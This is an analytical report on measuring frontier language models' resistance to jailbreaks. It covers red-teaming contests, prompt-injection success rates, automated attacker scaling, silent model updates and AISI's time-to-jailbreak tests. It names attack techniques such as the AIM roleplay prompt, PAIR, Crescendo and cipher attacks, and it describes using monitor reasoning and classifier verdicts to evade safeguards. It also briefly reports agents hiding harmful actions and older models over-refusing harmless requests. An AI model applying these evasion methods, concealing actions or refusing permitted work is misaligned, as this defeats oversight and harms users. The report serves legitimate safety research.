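AISI's fortyfold rise in expert time is strong evidence about finished systems, but AISI credits several changes, including safety training, real-time monitors and faster repair of known jailbreaks, and doesn't estimate how much each contributed.

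GPT-5.6 Sol withstood FAR.AI's toolkit with its classifiers on, but it withstood few of OpenAI's biology jailbreaks with them off. The attacks differed, so the gap between the two results doesn't measure how much the classifiers added. Still, an outsider who saw only FAR.AI's result could have concluded that OpenAI had trained a highly resistant model. OpenAI's figures, which showed how weak the model was without its safeguards, came two months later.

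## Whether capability or size explains the gains

A new flagship model is usually more capable than the one it replaces, so some of its resistance to jailbreaks might come from capability rather than safety work. In several tests, a developer's more capable models were harder to jailbreak than its less capable ones. Across developers, though, neither capability nor size predicts resistance well. With extra safety training, two small models from 2023 and 2024 became about as resistant to a set of published attacks as much more capable models.

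### Two opposite predictions

A more capable model should be better at recognising the purpose of a disguised request and at applying a safety policy to unfamiliar cases. But a model that can read more ciphers, follow longer instructions and stay in character more convincingly also gives attackers more ways to phrase a request.

Scoring adds a complication because a model can have a low attack success rate (ASR) either by refusing or by giving answers too poor to help anyone do harm.

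*Exploring Jailbreak Vulnerability Across Depth-Based Dynamic Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) separates capability from size by testing each model at several levels of ability. The researchers trained versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3 to answer from a middle layer as well as from the last one. Attacks with optimised strings worked best on the full models and worst on the shallowest versions. The researchers attribute the apparent safety of Llama 3's shallow versions to their limited ability to follow instructions. Llama 2's shallowest version was weak and still easy to jailbreak, so low capability doesn't reliably protect a model.

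### The agent red-teaming competition

The most widely cited evidence on capability comes from a public contest that Gray Swan AI, a company that tests AI systems, ran with the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) from 8 March to 6 April 2025. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes the design. Almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes by attacking 22 models from eight developers. The organisers hid the models' names and gave each model a job, simulated tools and rules to follow. The 44 scenarios included a medical clerk that must not reveal another patient's records and a sales agent that must not sell insulin for more than $35 a vial.

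The participants made about 1.8 million attempts, and more than 60,000 succeeded. Every model broke its rules at least once in every scenario. Attacks made directly in the chat had an average attack success rate of 5.7%, compared with 27.1% for prompt injections hidden in data the model read. Only the direct attacks resemble jailbreaks as most studies define them, and many of the rules came from the business using the model, not from its developer.

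The team then replayed 4,700 of the successful attacks on 19 models, including some that were not in the contest. They compared each model's average ASR with its score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions. The UK AI Security Institute reports an R² of 0.097 between the two.

### What the weak correlation means

R² is the share of the variation in one quantity that a straight-line prediction from another accounts for:

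$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}$$

Here *y* is a model's ASR, *ŷ* is the ASR that the line predicts from its GPQA score, and *ȳ* is the average ASR of all the models. GPQA scores account for 9.7% of the variation in ASR. Using them to predict each model's ASR gives a typical error only about 5% smaller than guessing the average every time, because √(1 − 0.097) ≈ 0.95.

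More capable models were slightly less vulnerable in the contest. An R² of 0.097 corresponds to a correlation of −0.31 between capability and ASR. If the calculation used all 19 models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.67 to +0.17. The results therefore can't rule out that capability reduces vulnerability fairly strongly or increases it slightly.

Comparisons of individual models illustrate how weak the link is. GPT-4.5 was about ten times larger than GPT-4o and scored higher on capability tests, but it was not correspondingly harder to attack. OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini were about equally capable but differed substantially in robustness. The team also found little or no correlation between attack success rate and release date, so the newer models in this sample were not clearly safer.

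*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise with 13 newer models and only prompt injections. Participants had to make the model take a harmful action and hide this in its final reply. The correlation between GPQA scores and ASR was again −0.31, which could easily be chance in a sample of 13 (p = 0.3). Both correlations come from models released by the end of 2025, but Gray Swan ran further rounds up to August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

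A sample that mixes developers can't isolate the effect of capability, because developers also differ in their safety training, data and priorities. A capable model whose developer has done little to defend it will weaken the correlation between capability and resistance, even if capability helps every model a little. In the second contest, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 both scored about 85% on GPQA, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time on Gemini and 4.8% on Kimi. Part of that gap comes from the test, since Gemini did worst in scenarios that involved operating a computer through screenshots, and Kimi wasn't tested on those because it can't process images.

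Comparing models from one developer removes some of these differences. Attacks succeeded 0.5% of the time on Claude Opus 4.5, 1.0% on Sonnet 4.5 and 1.3% on Haiku 4.5, so the more capable models were more resistant. Only Haiku had its reasoning turned on, and reasoning seemed to help Kimi K2 resist attacks slightly when Dziemian's team tested it both ways, so the true gap between Haiku and the others may be larger. But three models released within about two months of each other are a small sample, and Anthropic may have put more safety work into the most capable one.

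The same problem affects comparisons between generations. Dziemian and colleagues replayed 2,679 successful attacks, which worked 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. The newer model is more capable, but Google had also had longer to train it against attacks, and replaying old attacks favours a model that the attackers were not trying to break.

AISI, which had tested more than 30 frontier systems by late 2025, judges from experience that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort developers put into building and testing them. No developer publishes its safety spending, so outsiders cannot plot resistance against effort.

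### When the attacker is also a model

The link between capability and resistance is much stronger when the attackers are AI models. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) tested more than 600 pairs of attacker and target. The 29 targets ranged from a 1-billion-parameter Llama to OpenAI's o3. The attackers were open-weight models whose refusals the team had removed. These models used four automated methods, including PAIR and Crescendo, and had up to 25 attempts at each of 50 harmful requests.

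More capable targets were harder to jailbreak, and more capable attackers were better at jailbreaking. Across most of the targets, a curve based on the target's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, had an R² of 0.83. The team then modelled the ASR from the gap between the two models' scores. For the typical target, their fit is

$$\text{logit}(ASR) = 1.73\,\big[\text{logit}(a) - \text{logit}(t)\big] - 0.79, \qquad \text{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

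where *a* is the attacker's MMLU-Pro score and *t* is the target's, both as fractions. If attacker and target score the same, the formula gives an ASR of about 31%. If a developer replaces a target that scores 60% with one that scores 80%, and the attacker still scores 60%, the ASR falls to about 8%. Once the attacker also upgrades to a model that scores 80%, the ASR returns to 31%.

Under this model, resistance that comes from capability alone lasts only until attackers get better models. The model also supports the doubt about AI4I's comparison of Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, because AI4I attacked the later release with a newer version of Qwen.

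The fit leaves out Llama 3 8B and the three sizes of Llama 2, which were far more resistant than their scores predicted. Panfilov's team suggests that Meta's safety training explains this resistance. Llama 2 was known for refusing harmless requests, and Meta appears to have trained Llama 3 8B on attacks. Later Llama models returned to the general trend, so these gains came from choices that Meta did not continue.

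This study found a strong link and the Gray Swan contest found a weak one for several reasons. Panfilov's targets covered a much wider range of ability, and a correlation usually looks weaker among models that are all close to the frontier. The R² of 0.83 also excludes the four models that fit worst. Finally, the strongest targets in the study were more capable than every automated attacker, while the contest's attackers were people, who can learn from one success and reuse the idea elsewhere.

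Panfilov and colleagues forecast that human red-teamers will also become less effective as models become more capable than they are. They represent a human by an MMLU-Pro score of 89.8%, but a test score is a crude measure of what a professional jailbreaker can do after months of work on one system.

### Parameter counts

Size is even harder to study than capability, because developers of closed models rarely publish parameter counts. Xu and colleagues could give a size for only five of their ten models.

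| Model | Year | Parameters | Average ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 2023 | 7 billion | 61.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2024 | 7 billion | 56.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2024 | 8 billion | 41.6 |
| Qwen3-235B | 2025 | 235 billion | 61.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | 671 billion | 61.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 2023 | Not disclosed | 59.2 |
| o1-mini | 2024 | Not disclosed | 16.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Max | 2025 | Not disclosed | 35.1 |
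| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2025 | Not disclosed | 23.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2025 | Not disclosed | 23.6 |

Among the five models with known sizes, the two largest were about as easy to jailbreak as the 7-billion-parameter Mistral, and the most resistant was the 8-billion-parameter Llama. The four most resistant models overall have undisclosed sizes, so the study can't show whether size helped them. In the text, Xu puts both o1-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet at about 17%, but the individual attack results average 23.2% for Claude, almost the same as for Gemini.

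Even a published parameter count can be a misleading measure of a model's size. Qwen3-235B has 235 billion parameters but uses only 22 billion of them for each token it generates, so it is very large or medium-sized depending on which number one uses.

Studies of open-weight families, where developers do publish sizes, disagree about the effect of size. *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* (2026) found that vulnerability fell steeply with size within the Llama and Qwen families, but Microsoft's small Phi-3.5-mini and the larger Mixtral did not fit the pattern. *JailBound* (2026) found that ASR peaked at a mid-sized model in Qwen2.5 (14 billion parameters), Qwen3.5 (9 billion) and Google's Gemma (12 billion). Perhaps the smallest models were too weak to give useful harmful answers and the largest were better at refusing, but the study did not test this.

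*Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) compared seven models and found that larger ones tended to have a lower attack success rate (ASR), though with so few models the correlation could be due to chance (rank correlation −0.64, p = 0.12). Llama 3.2 3B was newer and smaller than Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3 8B, and it had a higher ASR, at 30.8% compared with 18.4% and 17.2%.

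Some recent small models resist jailbreaks far better than older large ones. In the aiXamine tests, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 withstood 97% of PAIR attacks, while GPT-4o withstood 5%. OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-4o's size, and Alibaba may have trained Qwen on similar attacks.

### Why a small new model can beat a large old one

One explanation is that developers' safety training is better than it was two or three years ago. Xu and colleagues hypothesise that recent models improved because developers trained them to reason about safety rules, used more outside red-teaming and combined several defences. Their tests of defences offer more direct evidence, because they hardened two small models with circuit-breaker training without changing the models' size.

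Xu's team reports the percentage by which this training cut the ASR of each attack. Applying those cuts to the original rates gives an average ASR of about 17% for Mistral 7B, down from 61.9%, and about 12% for Llama 3 8B, down from 41.6%. After one extra round of training, the small models therefore resisted these attacks about as well as o1-mini, though their accuracy on ordinary maths and logic tasks dropped slightly.

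The protection was uneven, as a multi-turn attack called ActorBreaker still succeeded about half the time on the hardened Llama. Crescendo performed similarly in Bullwinkel and colleagues' tests of the same defence. The hardened Llama still shows that training can raise resistance without adding size or capability, but closed developers have not said whether they use circuit breakers.

A second explanation is that newer models were trained on more attacks. Every contest and bounty programme adds to developers' collections of prompts that once worked, and they can train a small model on these as easily as a large one. Dziemian's team gave each participating developer the attacks that had succeeded against its own models. The explanation is also consistent with OpenAI's training of its GPT-6 models against automated attackers. A clean test would compare two copies of a model, one trained with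 the old attacks and one without, but none of the studies above did this for a frontier model.

The third candidate is distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one. The small model could learn the larger one's refusals. It could also learn to refuse only plain requests, if the training examples contain few disguised ones. Neither Xu's team nor Panfilov's tested distillation. The study of Llama's middle layers used a form of it, training the shallow versions to imitate the full model. The same method produced a resistant shallow version of Llama 3 and a vulnerable one of Llama 2.

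### What an attacker gains from a successful jailbreak

Even if capability did not affect the ASR, it would affect how useful a successful jailbreak is, because jailbreaks degrade a more capable model's answers less. On the five sets of biology questions in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, jailbreaks reduced accuracy by an average of 33.1% (20.4 percentage points) for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 7.7% (7.1 points) for Claude Opus 4.6 at its highest thinking effort.

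Suppose two models both have an ASR of 10%, and without a jailbreak the weaker one answers 60% of technical questions correctly and the stronger one 90%. If jailbreaks reduce their accuracy as much as they reduced Haiku's and Opus's, respectively, it falls to about 40% and 83%. An attacker who makes 100 attempts then gets about four correct answers from the weaker model and eight from the stronger one. The developer of the stronger model would have to cut its ASR to just under 5% to reduce its correct answers to about four.

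Ciphers account for much of the difference between the models. Anthropic researchers read transcripts from three of the models and found that a model's accuracy under a cipher depended strongly on whether it had decoded the question. Opus 4.5 could decode several ciphers that defeated Haiku 4.5. This decoding ability makes a model more useful to an attacker, but it might also help the model recognise a disguised request.

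A jailbroken Opus 4.6, at its highest thinking effort, outperformed an unjailbroken Sonnet 4.5 on all five sets of questions. An attacker may therefore do better with the jailbroken flagship than with a somewhat weaker model that has no safeguards. The strongest attack in the study, which automatically searches for text that misleads the classifiers, reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy by only about 2%.

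These figures probably understate what a real attacker would lose. For each jailbreak, the researchers tried ten ways of asking the questions and reported the best score, but an attacker without the correct answers can't tell which way works best. The models compared also differ in both tier and generation, and the loss changed more from Haiku to Sonnet to Opus than between successive releases in the same line.

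On average, the models lost 21.8% on GPQA, which needs the most reasoning of the five tests, and 12.0% on a test that mostly checks biological knowledge. In a preliminary experiment with a version of Opus 4.6 that Anthropic had not trained to refuse, some of the jailbreaks cut performance on a multi-step task with tools by 40% on average. Jailbreaking a frontier model may barely affect its ability to supply a fact but still greatly reduce its ability to carry out a long project.

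## Silent updates and retired models

A tester can compare two releases fairly only if both are available and each name refers to one fixed version. Developers often change which version a name refers to, and they withdraw most models within one to three years. Between March and June 2023, OpenAI made GPT-4 much more resistant to one popular jailbreak without changing its name. Anthropic has retired both Claude models that Appen compared.

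### What a model name refers to

A snapshot has a fixed name, usually with a date, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06. An alias, such as gpt-4o, points to whichever snapshot the developer chooses, so the same request may reach a different model later. In *Where can I check the model alias updates?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user tried to find out when gpt-4o had begun pointing to the August 2024 snapshot. GPT-4o came out in May 2024, so the alias had moved at least once. A study that reports testing "GPT-4o" without a date could have tested either version.

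Google's aliases switch automatically to each new stable Gemini model when it is released, according to Google Cloud. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* says that the model behind a cyber alias can change and depends on the customer's approved access. Two testers who use the same alias on the same day may therefore reach different models.

Anthropic changed its naming system with the Claude 4.6 generation. The name claude-sonnet-4-5 was an alias, but claude-sonnet-4-6 is itself a snapshot, and Anthropic releases any update under a new name. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* calls it a common misconception that these newer names get switched to later snapshots.

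A chat product can change in more ways, because the developer also controls its instructions, its settings and the choice of model. According to its *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI withdrew a new o4-mini snapshot in June 2025, less than a week after deploying it, because its monitoring had detected more flagged content. The snapshot was meant only to improve the length of answers. In January 2026 OpenAI changed GPT-5.2's default personality in ChatGPT and shortened the model's thinking time. It accidentally shortened thinking time in the Extended setting too, and restored it on 4 February. Nobody has shown that these changes made GPT-5.2 easier to jailbreak, but personality prompts and reasoning both changed ASRs substantially in tests of other models.

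An option in ChatGPT's menu can keep its name while the model behind it changes. In the thread *Why did 5.5 Medium switch to 5.6 Sol?*, the user ShaggyBeats complained about getting a different model without warning. According to a reply, GPT-5.6 Sol now powered the Medium, High and Extra High options on eligible plans.

### Whether a snapshot fixes the classifiers

A Claude snapshot has fixed weights, but Anthropic says other parts of the system can change under the same model name, including the safety classifiers, request router and sampling logic. It tells customers that when a stable model behaves unexpectedly, an update to these parts is the most likely cause.

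OpenAI sorts requests to GPT-5 by risk and says its enforcement criteria may change with usage or new model releases. Its documentation does not promise that a snapshot is exempt from these changes. OpenAI also says it is still calibrating its cyber safeguards, which differ between the API and Codex.

Anyone who attacks Claude Fable 5 in December 2026 may therefore be testing June's weights behind December's classifiers. A rerun of AI4I's comparison with a single attacking model would show how Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 compare now, but not necessarily how Fable 5 performed at launch, because its classifiers may have changed since then.

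Testers can also affect the safeguards they are trying to measure. If an organisation repeatedly sends high-risk requests to GPT-5, OpenAI returns errors and sends a warning, then cuts off access if the requests continue, usually after seven days. A long test comparing two models could end before the tester reaches the second one.

### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They wrote 100 sensitive questions that the models were not supposed to answer, and sent them first on their own and then with a jailbreak prompt called AIM. AIM tells the model to play an amoral chatbot, and had the most votes on a public jailbreak site. People labelled whether each reply answered the question directly.

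| Questions answered (%) | GPT-4, March | GPT-4, June | GPT-3.5, March | GPT-3.5, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 21 | 5 | 2 | 8 |
| With the AIM jailbreak | 78 | 31 | 100 | 96 |

GPT-4 improved by far more than chance would explain. GPT-3.5's changes of six and four questions are small enough to be noise. Shen and colleagues also found almost no change in GPT-3.5 between these two snapshots.

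Chen and colleagues suspected that OpenAI had added a stronger safety layer to GPT-4, but they could not inspect the system. GPT-4 had also become more reluctant in general, answering 97.6% of the questions in an opinion survey in March and 22.1% in June. It followed users' instructions less reliably too, which might weaken a jailbreak that works by telling the model to play a character. Because AIM was so popular, it was an obvious prompt for OpenAI to train against, so the drop from 78% to 31% is weak evidence about less familiar jailbreaks.

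Critics replied in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that the study had measured changes in behaviour, not a loss of ability. They mainly objected to a maths test in the study's first version, which asked whether 500 numbers were prime when all 500 were. They tried 500 numbers that weren't prime and concluded that the March GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime" and the June one almost always guessed "not prime".

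Chen's team later used a mixture of 500 primes and 500 non-primes, and GPT-4's accuracy still fell from 84.0% to 51.1%. The disagreement probably comes from the choice of numbers. Chen's team picked its non-primes at random, so many were even or ended in 5, and the March version could recognize those as non-prime. The critics had removed every number with a factor below 30.

The critics did not dispute the results on sensitive questions, and their distinction between ability and behaviour is, if anything, a reason to take those results seriously. Models acquire their abilities in a months-long training run that developers never repeat, but developers fine-tune them cheaply and often, and refusing a jailbreak is the kind of behaviour that fine-tuning changes.

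### Later evidence of drift

The clearest recent case concerns long conversations with users who may be losing touch with reality. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) tested GPT-5 through the API in early October 2025 and compared it with another project's results from mid-August. In August, GPT-5 showed roughly ten times as many harmful behaviours as helpful ones, and by October the ratio had reversed. GPT-4o gave about the same results both times, which suggests that the reversal came from a change in GPT-5 rather than in the test.

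Kaplan (2026) notes in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* that both runs of the study used an API name that OpenAI can point to an updated version. OpenAI updated GPT-5's fast model on 3 October to respond better to people in distress, although it announced that change for ChatGPT and not for the API. The study didn't test jailbreaks, but someone outside OpenAI who ran a jailbreak test on the same name in August and October could have tested two different models.

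*Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) cites a study by Liu and colleagues, who found that updates to GPT, Llama and Qwen models did not consistently improve their resistance to attack.

### Losing the old model

When a developer retires a model, outsiders can no longer test new attacks on it. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* promises at least 60 days' notice for public models and acknowledges that researchers lose models they need for comparative studies. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, though it announced the removal of GPT-4o only three months ahead.

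The table shows when the models in some of the main comparisons are retired from their developers' own APIs, according to the schedules published in November and December 2026.

| Comparison | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Appen: Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Sonnet 4.5 | Retired 28 Oct 2025 | Retired 30 Nov 2026 |
| OpenAI: o3 and GPT-5 | 11 Dec 2026 | 11 Dec 2026 |
| Appen and SPLX: GPT-4o and GPT-5 | 14 Jan 2027 | 11 Dec 2026 |
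| Cisco: Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 | 22 Jan 2027 | Not before 5 Feb 2027 |
| AI4I: Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 | Not before 9 Jun 2027 | Not before 1 Sep 2027 |

The dispute over whether GPT-5 was easier to jailbreak than GPT-4o will be very hard to settle after 11 December. A determined tester may still get access to a retired model, because OpenAI sometimes sells dedicated capacity for models it has shut down, and cloud providers that offer Claude set their own retirement dates for it. AI4I's comparison can still be repeated for at least six months.

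A company can also remove a model from its chat product before removing it from its API. According to Business Today's *OpenAI to retire GPT 5.5 from ChatGPT, Work and Codex*, OpenAI announced that GPT-5.5 would leave ChatGPT and Codex on 14 October 2026 but stay in the API. OpenAI's schedule from mid-November gave no date for its removal from the API. Testers can still compare GPT-5.5 with GPT-6 Astra through the API, but not inside ChatGPT, which has its own instructions and classifiers.

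Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of its retired models and hopes to make the models publicly available again at some point. Until then, only Anthropic can run new attacks against Claude 3.5 Sonnet on its own platform.

### Retired tests, judges and attackers

Tests are retired too. Scale AI's *Adversarial Robustness* leaderboard ranked models by how many seriously harmful answers they gave to 1,000 single-message prompts. Ten full-time red-teamers wrote the prompts, 91.5% of which did not target a particular model. This reduces the advantage that newer models get from prompts designed to beat older ones. However, the red-teamers had trained mostly on Llama 2 13B, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, which Scale AI acknowledged might have helped or hurt those models.

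Scale AI marked the leaderboard as deprecated in January 2025. Its later test, FORTRESS, uses different prompts and scoring, so a model's place on the old leaderboard can't be compared with a newer model's FORTRESS score. OpenAI replaced its jailbreak tests in 2026, so its scores from before and after the change can't be compared either.

Judges are often commercial models, so their developers retire them too. Anthropic withdrew Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the three FORTRESS judges, in February 2026, and OpenAI is due to shut down another, o3, on 11 December. Unless Scale AI has access to them elsewhere, it will have to score future models with a different panel. Anthropic also removed Claude Sonnet 4, Dhahbi and Thimmaraju's grader, from its API in June.

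An attacking model with open weights avoids this problem because anyone can keep a copy, as AI4I's team could have done with its older Qwen model.

### What a repeatable comparison needs

A tester who wants others to be able to check a comparison should use fixed snapshots, attack the old and new models in the same week, keep every answer, give them all to one judge panel, and rerun the attacker on every target. Testing in the same week reduces the chance that the developer changes its classifiers between the two runs.

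Stored answers remain useful after a model is no longer available. When AI4I replaced its judges partway through, it could rescore the answers from Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. Chen and colleagues published all their prompts and the models' responses, and the critics credited them with making the experiments easy to reproduce.

Jailbreaks often fail on the next model for reasons unrelated to its overall resistance, so an attacker has to start again with each target. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) tested four generations of Google's open-weight Gemma with software that evolves a varied set of attack prompts, running it three times against each generation. Attacks evolved on other generations succeeded against Gemma 4 only 1.4–2.8% of the time. Attacks evolved on Gemma 4 succeeded 12.3% of the time, so replaying only old attacks would have made it look several times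 as resistant as it was.

With fresh attacks, the attack success rate was 19.0% for Gemma 2, 33.7% for Gemma 3 and 12.3% for Gemma 4. Gemma 3 had the highest rate in every run, but the result is only directional because three runs are too few to establish statistical significance.

Saved jailbreaks may also fail when replayed on the same model, because changing only the date in the system prompt can change the result. *The Date You Didn't Set* (2026) reports that saved jailbreaks from one attack, DeepInception, worked between 58% and 93% of the time under different plausible dates, and 1% of the time when the prompt gave the year as 1963. A tester using the API can set the same date for every run, but few studies report the date.

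Kaplan recommends testing an unchanged model twice to measure how much its results vary by chance. Chen's team did this with GPT-3.5 on the opinion survey, and 2.8% of answers differed between runs of the March version and 7.0% between runs of the June version. Between the two versions, 27% of answers differed, so the change was much larger than chance variation.

Kaplan also recommends testing with reasoning on and off. He fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. With reasoning on, the model's answers looked the same as those of a model trained on correct advice, even when three-quarters of the training advice was harmful. With reasoning off, its answers got steadily worse as the harmful share rose. The experiment used small models and plain requests, but a developer that changes the default reasoning setting could hide or expose a similar weakness.

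According to Kaplan, the judge doesn't have to be accurate, because its biases cancel out if they are the same before and after a change. That assumption is reasonable when comparing one model before and after fine-tuning, but less safe when comparing two releases, because a judge's error rate can differ between models. People should therefore check a sample of the verdicts for each release.

None of the studies below meets every condition.

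| Study | Conditions it meets | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Fixed snapshots, hand-labelled and published answers | One fixed jailbreak |
| Ford and colleagues | The same prompts for both generations | Different raters in each round, no adaptive attacker |
| AI4I, Fable 5 and 5.1 | One judge panel, new attacks on each model | Different attacking models, runs months apart |
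| Deniz and colleagues | Closed models tested within two months, PAIR rerun on each | One attempt per prompt |
| OpenAI, fixed prompts for GPT-6 | The same prompts and graders, classifiers off | Prompts written to beat older models |
| *JailMeter* | 11 attack methods and one judge for 12 models | Published attacks only |
| *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* | Fixed weights, new attacks on each generation | Three runs per model |

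## How long government experts need to break each model

Experts at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) have found a universal jailbreak in every system whose safeguards they have tested, so their results differ mainly in how long the search took. Some systems took minutes to break, while the strongest biology safeguards in AISI's first public report lasted more than seven hours. OpenAI's system cards give times for cyberattack jailbreaks of two models from 2026. AISI needed six hours to break GPT-5.5's safeguards, and its jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 often took a matter of hours. These tests covered different subjects and gave the testers different kinds of access, so the times don't form a single trend.

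### How AISI attacks a system

AISI's testers act as attackers and try to get answers that break the developer's own policies. The institute began testing models in November 2023, and a May 2024 update covered safeguards as well as dangerous abilities. Developers take part voluntarily, as Anthropic and OpenAI have. AISI announced a new research agreement with Google DeepMind in December 2025, and in May 2026 it began a partnership with Microsoft that includes safeguard testing.

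Testers normally reach the model through an API. Developers sometimes give them access before release, or to a version with different safeguards from the public one. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI also showed AISI the exact wording of its policies, the reasoning of the monitor that decides whether to block an answer, and the classifiers' verdicts as they came in. Security researchers call this grey-box access because the tester can see some of the system's inner workings.

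Grey-box access makes the search much faster. When an attack fails, an outsider sees only a refusal or a blocked answer and has to guess the cause. AISI's testers could see how the monitor classified the request and change only the part that caused the failure. An equally skilled criminal would probably need longer, and AISI expects a novice would need far longer.

Testers measure the time it takes them to find a universal jailbreak. Some jailbreaks get past the safeguards but degrade the model's answers too much to be useful, so testers also have to check that the answers are still accurate. For example, after OpenAI's automated search found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol, the company tried it on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks that can take hundreds of steps.

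| GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym | Tasks solved (%) |
|---|---|
| No jailbreak, blocking off | 83.6 |
| Jailbreak, blocking off | 83.0 |
| Jailbreak, blocking on | 10.0 |
| Jailbreak, blocking on, after OpenAI's fixes | 0 |

The first two rows show that the jailbreak barely reduced the model's ability. The third shows that it rarely got through a whole task without being blocked. OpenAI's fixes then stopped this attack, but a different one could still work.

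AISI's times cover only the search for a jailbreak. Once experts have spent seven hours finding a universal jailbreak, anyone who has it can reuse it on each new request in seconds, until the developer notices and blocks it.

### Ten minutes and seven hours

In December 2025, AISI published a comparison of two unnamed systems. Finding a jailbreak for biological misuse took 10 minutes on one system and more than seven hours on the other, at least 42 times as long. The two jailbreaks worked about equally well. Before then, AISI had shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*.

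The time experts need to break a system depends on which attacks are public at the time of the test, as well as on the system. Experts broke the 10-minute system with a public attack but needed a new one for the seven-hour system, so the two times measure different kinds of work. If nobody had published the first attack, the 10-minute system might have lasted much longer. If someone published the second, the seven-hour system would fall in minutes until its developer blocked the attack.

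The difference still provides meaningful protection, because few would-be attackers can invent a jailbreak, though most can copy a public one. The testers also had six more months of practice by the second test, which should have made them faster.

Luck is harder to rule out, because AISI reports one time for each system. Suppose that finding a jailbreak is like waiting for a good idea that is equally likely to arrive at any moment. If two systems are equally hard to break, the chance that one of them takes at least *r* times as long as the other, with the slower one named in advance, is

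$$P = \frac{1}{1+r}$$

For *r* = 42, this is 1/43, or about 2%. The waiting-time model is crude, since testers try known attacks before looking for new ones, but it suggests that the two systems did differ. The "fortyfold" figure is still imprecise. With one observation of each system, the same model gives a 95% interval for the true ratio of about 1.1 to more than 1,600.

The two systems may also come from different developers, which could account for part of the gap. Davies said in his talk that some developers' latest models took about 30 minutes to break and others' about five hours, a tenfold difference within one generation. The whole fortyfold gap would reflect progress if the same developer made both systems, but if the 10-minute system came from a developer with weak safeguards and the seven-hour system from one with strong safeguards, a tenfold difference between developers would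 leave only a fourfold improvement.

### Differences by developer, subject and access

The table puts the published times side by side. The first row comes from AISI's report and the other two from Davies's talk.

| What differs | Shorter time | Longer time | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two leading systems, released six months apart, on biology | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours | At least 42 |
| One model, on other harmful subjects and on biology | About 10 minutes | About 5 hours | About 30 |
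| Latest models from different developers | About 30 minutes | About 5 hours | About 10 |

The gap between subjects within one model is almost as large as the gap between the two systems released six months apart. As AISI notes about its own results, a developer's progress can therefore look dramatic or negligible depending on what the tester asks about. The safeguards' coverage was uneven even within a subject, and testers found some malicious requests that a system would answer without a jailbreak.

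The developer gap is the smallest of the three and the easiest to produce by chance. Under the waiting-time model, two equally strong systems would differ by tenfold or more about 18% of the time. But other evidence supports a real difference between developers. AISI found that basic, publicly available jailbreaks still worked on some very recent systems, and FAR.AI's cost estimates in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* differ between developers by more than a hundredfold.

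AISI's report also describes attacks on open-weight models as very fast, about as fast as attacks on the less well defended closed models.

In October 2026, AISI published tests of filtering dangerous material out of training data, a defence that might still work when an attacker has the model itself. The tests used open-weight protein models, which are trained on biological data and do not chat. Filtering removed the targeted abilities with little damage to others, but the protection did not necessarily last after further training. An attacker who has the missing data may therefore be able to restore those abilities.

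### The case that investment drives the gains

Davies recalled that when he started in the field, people thought smarter models might understand an attack well enough to refuse it. AISI has seen little sign of this, in its contest with Gray Swan or elsewhere, and attributes improved resistance to developers' investment in defences.

The best evidence for AISI's view is that one model took about 30 times as long to break on biology as on other subjects. Capability can't explain a difference within one model. The timing also fits, because the systems that were harder to break appeared after several companies added new layers of safeguards.

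However, AISI acknowledges that subjects with few innocent uses may be easier to defend. Equal investment might therefore still leave biology better protected than hacking, for example. OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.6 are consistent with this. On deliberately difficult test sets, OpenAI's monitoring system caught 94.8% of the biology cases and 80.6% of the cyber cases. OpenAI treats both subjects as high-risk and uses the same monitor design for both. The gap could come from the subjects themselves, from the amount of work put into each, or from the test sets, which OpenAI built separately.

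OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of computing on chips equivalent to Nvidia's A100 to search for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, which is the closest thing to a public measure of investment. AISI's experts still found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing, though the search may have made their work harder.

A company's investment in safeguards doesn't reach all its products equally either. AISI attributes some of the differences it found to companies' decisions about which systems get their most advanced safeguards. According to OpenAI, for example, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna launched with the safeguards it had built for their GPT-5.6 counterparts, while Astra got additional cyber controls. Any improvement that outsiders find between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol at launch should therefore come mainly from the model itself.

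### GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra

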